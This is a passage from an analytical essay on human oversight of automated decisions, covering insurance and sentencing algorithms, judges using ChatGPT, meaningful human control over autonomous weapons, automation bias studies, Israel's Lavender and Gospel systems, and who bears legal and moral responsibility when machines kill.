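California passed a more direct rule, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The law bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

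The rule applies only to refusals, so insurers can still use software to approve care. This makes sense because a patient may die if care is mistakenly refused, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Most requests are routine, so the rule also keeps much of the speed of automation.

Requiring a doctor's decision doesn't guarantee that the doctor will think about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law tries to prevent this by specifying what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum review time. The law would not have helped Lokken much even if he had lived in California, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage plans.

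### Risk scores at sentencing

Courts have allowed algorithms to inform decisions but insisted that the judge must make them. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. It rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

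Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't see how the program worked, and because it based his score on the behaviour of a group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It noted that he could check the answers and public records that went into the program. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports to judges must include warnings, for example that the company keeps its method secret and that some studies had found the scores might wrongly rate minority offenders as riskier.

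The warnings seem weak, because a judge who learns that a score might be biased still can't tell whether it is. An Austrian who is refused a phone contract can at least have a court inspect the secret method, which Loomis could not. The GDPR wouldn't have helped him even in Europe, since criminal justice falls under a separate EU directive, which also restricts solely automated decisions. The Wisconsin court formally preserved human decision-making, but it relied on the sentencing judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

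### A judge who consulted ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a similar problem in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer must waive the fees for an autistic boy's treatment. In January 2023 he upheld a lower court's decision in the family's favor. His judgment included several questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers.

The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot only after reaching his decision. But it held that AI may not replace a judge in interpreting the law, weighing the evidence or deciding the case. Judges who use AI must disclose this, check the results and protect people's private information. The court also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, which the body did in December 2024.

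Both courts therefore approved the use of a machine on the understanding that it had not affected the result. That is a strange test, because a tool that never affects a decision is pointless, and outsiders can't check what a judge had decided before using it. The Colombian court's rules on disclosure and verification are more useful, since lawyers can find out whether a judge followed them.

Official bodies have since taken the same position on replacing judges. In July 2025 the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala barred its district judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. In her 2025 report to the General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warned against replacing human judges with AI. The AI Act's preamble says that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity". AI has a larger role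 in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes since November 2025. Both sides have to agree to it, and a human arbitrator reviews the result.

### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks these rules protect the wrong thing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he found that none of the main reasons for such a right justifies it in general. Machines are sometimes at least as accurate as people. Many officials don't listen to the people they judge or give them reasons, and an agency can add a hearing or an explanation to an automated process. Human judges, like machines, generalise from groups, often without realising it. Huq would not use machines for tasks unsuited to prediction. For other tasks, he proposed "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which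 people could enforce in court.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme provides some support for his view. From 2015 to 2019 the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The software spread each person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving such demands.

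The averaging rule was wrong whether a person or a computer applied it, and a court that could have tested the design early on would have protected far more people than individual appeals did. But the government had previously relied on staff to check with employers before raising a debt, and an official looking at a payslip would have seen the mistake at once. The scheme saved money by removing most of this work.

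Good design also involves choices that accuracy can't settle. A risk score is calibrated if the predicted share of people with each score really do reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score had wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, and both claims can be true.

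| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 800 | 200 |
| Share of those labelled high risk who reoffend | 60% (480) | 60% (120) |
| Share of people who don't reoffend but were labelled high risk | 64% (320 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The label means the same in both groups, yet a person in group A who will never commit another crime is over six times as likely to receive it. Researchers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no score can be equal in all these respects unless it predicts perfectly. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Huq could correctly answer that human judges make the same trade-off without admitting it, and that software at least makes it visible. But people then need a say in that choice as well as a right to a well-tested system.

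Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman (2019) raise a different worry, that using machines may change what people expect of justice. Machines are good at applying rules consistently, so courts that rely on them may come to value consistency more and mercy or attention to unusual cases less. A system could then pass every test of quality because the tests had changed to favour what it does well.

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that a criminal sentence should come from someone who can take responsibility for it and answer to the person sentenced. This is close to the argument that judges should be open to the same judgement themselves. Designing a better machine would not meet either demand. Huq could reply that upholding these values does harm if human judges wrongly imprison more people than a machine would.

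Evidence about what people want partly supports both sides. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked thousands of Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. The participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave understandable reasons. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the machine's accuracy and thoroughness than from concern that it would treat people without dignity. If so, the preference for human judges might fade as machines improve. However, the participants were rating imaginary cases whose outcomes did not affect them.

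The most serious problem for Huq is that even a good system gets some people's cases wrong. Software that assesses 96% of patients correctly may well count as well calibrated, in which case the other 4% have received exactly what his right promises. A patient among them wants someone to look at her case again and be able to change the result. A tested machine could decide first and a person could hear appeals, as Article 22 already requires for some decisions. For benefits, loans and many medical bills, this is probably better than either alone, provided that appealing is easy and payments continue in the meantime. An appeal comes too late once a hospital has given away a bed or a missile has struck, so in those cases any human judgement has to come before the machine acts.

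## Does human approval make the decision a human one?

Suppose a targeting program flags a farmhouse as an ammunition store, and a missile launches only if a captain approves. She approves. She is in the loop, and the program only recommended the strike. But if she couldn't tell whether the program was right, or had no time to check, the result would have been the same if the program had launched the missile itself.

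Such an approval lacks what is called "meaningful human control." The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments still disagree about what it requires. Shany and Shereshevsky describe a broad meaning, under which people could exercise control at any stage, including when they design a weapon or decide to deploy it. They also describe a narrow one, under which a person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision itself, as the captain can in theory.

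### Knowledge, time and the power to refuse

To judge the recommendation, the captain needs evidence independent of the program's conclusion. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose software flags someone as a threat. An officer watches the video, sees that the person is unarmed, and prevents a mistake. She could not have done this if she had seen only a name and a probability. The captain likewise needs to see why the program flagged the farmhouse and know how often it has been wrong about similar buildings.

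A person approving a machine's decision also needs time to judge it. Operators of Israel's Iron Dome, which fires interceptors at incoming rockets, have only a split second to cancel a launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, therefore consider the system autonomous in practice. The problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out, adding a person doesn't guarantee effective control over a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

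Finally, she must be able to refuse without being punished. If she has to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, she will probably learn to approve.

When nobody can approve each attack, limits on place, duration and type of target can partly replace that approval. The crew of an aircraft carrying Britain's Brimstone missile can mark a particular target with a laser, or program the missile to search a set area for armoured vehicles and attack what it finds. In the second case, they control the attack mainly by what they exclude, so they need to know whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby.

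Limits on time and place depend on each other. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach anything within 10 kilometres in six minutes and anything within 100 kilometres in an hour, an area a hundred times as large. Unless its software confines it to a smaller area, the person who launched it is unlikely to know what the drone will encounter.

How much human control is enough depends partly on the target. A split-second veto may be acceptable for Iron Dome because the rockets it intercepts have nobody aboard. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack only objects, but not for weapons that kill people.

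### Tracking and tracing

Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a general account of control for judging between such positions.

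Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose fear of open spaces stops him from going outside to rescue someone fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to go but can't act on it. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people behind it as a single process of this kind, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

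The first is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Getting the right result isn't enough. In one of their examples, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

The captain's program could have a similar fault. Suppose it flagged the farmhouse because lorries come and go there at night, as they did at the ammunition stores in its training data. The farmhouse really is an ammunition store, so the missile hits a lawful target. But the program would also have flagged the farmhouse if it had been a bakery, because bakeries have lorries at night too.

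The system must also respond if the captain's reasons change. If children walk into the yard, she has a strong reason to wait. She can act on that reason if a camera shows her the children and she can call off the strike, but not if the program reports only lorries.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the program relies on lorries but assume that checking targets is the army's job. The captain knows that she will have to answer for the strike but thinks the program can recognise ammunition, so nobody understands both. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this produces a responsibility gap. Here, telling the captain about the lorries could close it. They add that operators should check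 beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers should make this check possible.

On this account, human approval of each attack doesn't guarantee control and isn't always necessary for it. A drone used in an empty desert by a commander who understands it well might meet both conditions without such approval. Control also doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon against a town can meet both conditions, which is one reason she is to blame.

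The account is less definite about whose reasons count. Suppose a general sets a policy that accepts five civilian deaths as the price of destroying an ammunition store, but the captain who approves the strike would accept none. A program that follows the policy tracks the general's reasons, not the captain's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow this, because the relevant people can include designers, policymakers and legislators as well as operators. On their account, a strike can therefore be under human control even if the person who approves it has almost no control over it.

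### Do people correct machines?

A useful reviewer has to accept a machine's good advice and reject its bad advice. Automation bias can kill people, but so can its opposite, "algorithm aversion", which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. In 2003, errors by the American Patriot missile's automated identification system and operators' habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a computer that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

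*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming experiments. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible.

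| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, when a robot that was guessing disagreed with people, their decisions became less accurate than a coin toss. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

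Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their memories, never learned whether they had been right, and didn't know that the advice was random, so following the robot made sense if they thought it remembered better than they did. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they recommend testing people with military or police experience. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show that people trust a robot more than they would trust a colleague.

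*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared how people respond to advice from an AI and from a human. It surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and in most rounds could change their answer. When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, people changed their answers most often for the human. When the adviser was described as still undergoing testing, they changed their answers more often for the AI.

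Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more trusting. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, and these figures combine responses to good and bad advice. The sample also included few experts, with only 25 people correctly answering both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

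In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets were also more influenced by an adviser described as extensively tested, as they should have been. But they rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did.

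This suggests that training may help, though the experiment doesn't prove it. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were better at identifying aircraft to begin with. The cadets were also students answering a survey rather than officers at war. The task also couldn't measure another kind of automation bias, which is failing to notice a danger because the machine gave no warning.

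The percentages in these experiments aren't directly comparable, but the results probably differ largely because Kahn and colleagues' participants could check the machine's answer for themselves, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to rely on. If so, showing reviewers the evidence will achieve more than telling them to be sceptical.

People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, participants often doubted a robot's moral understanding. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None said they had followed it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may not realise or admit it. A targeting program also rarely presents its output as moral advice. It labels a building as an ammunition store, and the captain may treat this as a fact even if she would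 never accept a computer's advice on whom to kill.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza is a hard test of whether human approval amounts to control. The Israeli military used one system, Gospel, to recommend buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people marked by mistake.

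The 20-second check that +972 reported often established only whether the target was male, so it could have caught few of these mistakes. It would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or a man with the same name as a fighter. According to Human Rights Watch, one officer reportedly said he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement published by *The Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence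 commanders were willing to accept.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the military's records. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that officers followed it, and six officers may not have known what happened in every unit. Even if the reviews were longer, the problem would remain under Kahn and colleagues' explanation, because it moves the important decision to the commanders. If they chose to accept a certain risk of error, a careful officer who applied their standard would still approve some attacks on the wrong people. The commanders would have more control over the result than the officer.

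If +972's figures are right, lack of time doesn't excuse the short reviews. One officer working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, 20 officers working the same hours could finish in eight weeks. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a method that creates time pressure and then use that pressure to excuse inadequate precautions. This seems right for a list of suspects that an army compiles over months, though an officer facing an incoming missile has a better excuse.

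Less is publicly known about how officers reviewed Gospel's recommendations, but the system's speed shows why reviewers may fall behind. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a machine it used in the 2021 war, apparently Gospel, produced 100 a day. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US unit using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Some of the people no longer needed were presumably doing work that a computer does better, but others may have been checking for mistakes.

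### Whether oversight rules can do harm

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which, according to the evidence, people do badly. He argued that such policies therefore give governments a false sense of security and make it easier to justify using faulty or controversial systems.

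In an invented example, an army has a program that recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrongly. Nobody would let it fire missiles by itself, so the army adds a reviewer. She catches 20 of the mistakes and approves the other 980 strikes, of which 80, or about 8%, are wrong. If the army was going to use the program anyway, she has prevented 20 wrongful strikes. But if the army would have rejected the program without a reviewer, her presence has made 80 wrongful strikes possible.

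Green also complains that oversight rules let the agencies and companies behind a system avoid blame, because they can point to the person who approved the decision when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Whether a court could convict the reviewer is a separate question, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. An officer who is given a name and 20 seconds to review it has little control, although she may still be to blame for agreeing to work that way.

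Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. This is a good model for welfare offices and hospitals. It is harder to apply to a secret targeting program, though a parliamentary committee with access to classified test results could take on part of the public's role. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have established safeguards, including meaningful human control.

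### What the power to refuse preserves

Shany and Shereshevsky partly defend human approval. They accept for the sake of argument that soldiers defer heavily to decision-support systems, though they note that the evidence is mixed and that commanders may also rely too much on human intelligence officers. They still see an important difference between these systems and autonomous weapons, because a soldier can refuse a recommendation.

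Their argument depends on what soldiers defer to. The captain may trust the program to determine whether the farmhouse is a lawful target. But the law doesn't oblige her to attack every lawful target, so she still has to choose whether to attack this one. Following the program is also her choice. Shany and Shereshevsky add that soldiers often act under intense pressure from superiors and comrades, yet the law still treats them as free enough to be guilty of crimes, so it would be odd to say that pressure from a computer removes that freedom.

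This is a good reply to anyone who claims that automation bias turns every decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. A reviewer who almost always agrees may still refuse when it matters most, as Petrov did when he rejected a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. But Shany and Shereshevsky are defending only a formal ability to choose, and they say that the legality of these systems depends mostly on whether they are accurate and reliable. The ability also matters little if the soldier has nothing to respond to. Orwell could spare the enemy soldier because he saw the man holding up his trousers. An officer looking at a name on a list is just as free to refuse, but has no comparable reason to do so.

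### When approval is more than a formality

The captain's approval is more than a formality only if the facts about the farmhouse could change her answer. She therefore needs evidence she can check independently, such as recent video, and knowledge of the program's typical mistakes. If it tends to mistake bakeries for ammunition stores, she should know to check for signs of a bakery, such as flour.

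The captain's workload has to leave room for judgement. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, so the hundredth recommendation of a shift may get less of it than the first. An army could limit how many recommendations each officer reviews and let the rest wait. If there is no answer by the deadline, the missile should stay on the ground. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. The captain might have to record what she thinks the building is before she sees the program's assessment.

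Refusing must also have an effect. If a superior routinely sends rejected targets to other officers until one approves, the captain's refusal only delays the strike. She should also be able to report a pattern of errors to someone with the power to suspend the program, since rejecting targets one at a time won't fix the underlying problem.

An army can test whether its officers catch mistakes in the recommendations they review. Airport security services do this with their X-ray staff by inserting images of fake weapons into the pictures they examine. An army could similarly add known mistakes to the recommendations, with a safeguard to prevent any from leading to a real strike. If the officers approve nearly all of these mistakes, their approval is a formality, however long they spend on it. The test should also include recommendations known to be correct, because an officer who rejects everything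 would catch every mistake too.

Even an officer who passes this test controls only part of the decision. Other people chose the program, set its threshold and decided how many civilian deaths to accept, and her approval doesn't make those choices hers.

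## Which people are responsible when a machine kills unlawfully?

In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant launches an autonomous drone to destroy army lorries on a mountain road, but it attacks a bus and kills 14 evacuees. Investigators find no order to attack civilians, no broken sensor and no mistake in the code. The software had learned from earlier missions that dark vehicles driving close together were usually military, and the bus was dark and close behind another vehicle. The lieutenant, her colonel and the engineers all say truthfully that they neither wanted nor expected the attack on the bus.

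If there is a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame for the 14 deaths. A criminal court might also convict nobody, but for different reasons. A civil court can sometimes order a company to pay even if nobody deserves blame.

### How the gap is supposed to arise

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

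A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and its manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some systems learn by trial and error, so their makers have to allow some mistakes. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run almost perfectly and still be unable to predict what a particular lift will do. Matthias thought that society was unlikely to give up such machines. Almost two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution.

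Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons, with four premises:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The machine can't bear it.
3. The programmers can't, because an autonomous machine may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
4. The commander can't, because her orders don't determine what the machine chooses.

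If all four are true, it is wrong to use the weapon. Sparrow bases the requirement of responsibility on respect. He says that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

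Like Véliz, he rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment means nothing to something that can't suffer. For a machine to be responsible, its suffering would also have to matter enough that people who punished it by mistake would feel they owed it something. A robot like that would be a person, so an army that sent it to war to spare its soldiers would have to worry about the robot's safety too.

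Armies usually say the commander is responsible, as she is when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow agrees about the weapons that existed in 2007. But he thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander would take the blame for a choice she didn't control. The army would be unfair to her if it blamed her, and to the people killed if it didn't.

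### Objections to the argument

Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether a responsibility gap would be as bad as Sparrow supposes. The gap might make armies careless, but a government can encourage care without blaming anyone, for example by making manufacturers pay for every failure. A war with few wrongful deaths also seems better than one with many, even if no one is to blame for the few and someone is to blame for each of the many. This doesn't fully answer Sparrow's point about respect, since the victims' families aren't complaining about how many people died. But an honest explanation and compensation might show them enough respect, even if there is no one to punish.

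In the same year, John Danaher argued that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients may feel guilty for years whatever she does, and letting a machine choose could spare her that. This is plausible for a hospital that has openly debated its rules, but the attack on the bus wasn't a tragic choice. Relief from guilt is also more worrying in an army. Filler (2026) writes in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement.

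In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no moral responsibility for them. If a drone really decided to attack a bus, it is a moral agent and should answer for the attack. Otherwise, people made the decisions and should answer for them. Robillard takes the second view, writing that there are "no killer robots, just us" in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

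Sparrow had already described a possible counterexample. A ten-year-old soldier who shoots a prisoner makes a real decision, but he doesn't understand it well enough to be fully responsible, and his commander doesn't fully control him. The law deals with such cases mainly by punishing the recruiter. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, without having to decide who was responsible for each of the children's acts. A state could similarly make it a crime to deploy certain weapons.

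Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to machines. For instance, people can object to what a machine does and correct it. That is a reasonable way to deal with a faulty lift, but if engineers retrain the drone, the families of the people on the bus are unlikely to feel that anyone has answered to them.

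Other philosophers think the people who program and deploy the machine have more control than Sparrow allows. Leveringhaus agrees with Heller, arguing in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) that these weapons only carry out their programmers' targeting decisions, though this description fits less well when the weapon has learned its targeting rule. Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The lieutenant couldn't choose which vehicle the drone would attack, but if she hadn't launched it, the evacuees would still be alive.

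This kind of control isn't enough for blame. Someone who lends her car to a careful friend has it too, because she could prevent the friend from having an accident in the car by refusing to lend it. Whether she is to blame depends on the risk she knew she was taking and her reason for taking it. In a doctoral thesis, Porter traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate, even if they later lose control of the system and no longer know what it is doing. They are to blame if their purpose in delegating didn't justify the risk.

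The best answer to Sparrow seems to be that several people controlled the risk that the drone would attack something like the bus, even though nobody controlled that particular attack. If tests had shown that the drone often confused buses with lorries and the colonel sent it anyway, he is to blame. If the people involved had tested it thoroughly and had a good reason to use it, perhaps no one is to blame. The same is true when a gust of wind carries a carefully aimed shell into a house, so this remaining gap in responsibility isn't unique to intelligent machines.

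### What a prosecutor must prove against the operator

A person can be morally to blame for taking a risk without being guilty of a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Knowingly taking a lesser risk, which lawyers call recklessness, is usually not enough for a conviction.

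| What the lieutenant believed when she launched the drone | Likely result under Article 30 |
|---|---|
| It would attack the bus, and she wanted it to | Guilty |
| It was virtually certain to attack the bus, though she wanted only to hit the lorries | Guilty |
| There was a 20% chance that it would attack a bus | Not guilty |
| It was safe, because she hadn't read the test report | Not guilty |

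The 20% case is the most troubling, because launching the drone would be appalling. Some other courts could convict her. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that reckless attacks on civilians can be criminal. Many countries also punish manslaughter or serious neglect of military duty, so her own country could try her even if the International Criminal Court couldn't.

Proving what the operator believed may also be difficult. Human Rights Watch points out that an operator may be unable to understand how the weapon reaches its decisions. Such ignorance helps the defence, which unfortunately gives armies a reason to limit what they tell operators.

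The legal scholar Neha Jain has looked for existing doctrines that could fill the gap, as Danaher explains in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. Criminal law has long treated someone who sends an unknowing child to deliver a bomb as the person who delivered it. That doctrine would cover an operator who used a drone to murder people. It doesn't cover the bus case, because the lieutenant had no criminal plan for the drone to carry out.

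A similar gap exists when only humans make the mistakes. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship killed 42 people in an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, and the general in charge said the attack wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional. Autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common, because any failure that surprises their users is unintentional.

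### Why a drone isn't a criminal subordinate

The colonel might seem easier to convict, because commanders can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly.

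This rule requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A drone can't commit one, since it has no intent or knowledge and the court can try only human beings. If the lieutenant didn't commit a crime either, there was none for the colonel to prevent. The duty to have the offender punished also makes no sense for a drone. Article 28 would apply if the lieutenant had launched the drone to kill the evacuees, because the drone would then just be her weapon.

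Oddly, under this rule the colonel could go to prison for carelessly failing to stop a murderous sergeant, but not for carelessly failing to withdraw a drone that keeps attacking buses. In his report to the United Nations, Heyns suggested that states might need to amend the rules on command responsibility. An amended rule could punish a commander who knew or should have known that a weapon was likely to attack civilians and didn't stop its use. The commander could still claim ignorance after the drone's first attack on a bus, but that claim would be hard to believe after the third.

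### Suing the manufacturer

The families could sue the drone's manufacturer for negligence. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths. Evidence that the company had never tested the drone on buses, for example, would help their case. A product liability claim focuses on the product instead, so a company can be liable for a defective machine even if its engineers were careful.

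The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. Claimants still have to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a product is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely.

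The directive also addresses Matthias's problem. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to learn after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A company can still defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, though member states may restrict this defence.

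These rules will help someone hit by a car much more than the families of people killed in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that federal law barred claims over combat operations, including those against the manufacturers. The US Supreme Court had also ruled in 1988 that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Even without these obstacles, as Heyns noted, most victims would have to sue in a foreign country and would often lack the resources.

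### The Uber crash in Tempe

Courts have already faced parts of this problem with driverless cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk (Fortune, 2019).

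Uber had also turned off automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. She was looking down until about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work. Uber later told the investigators that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

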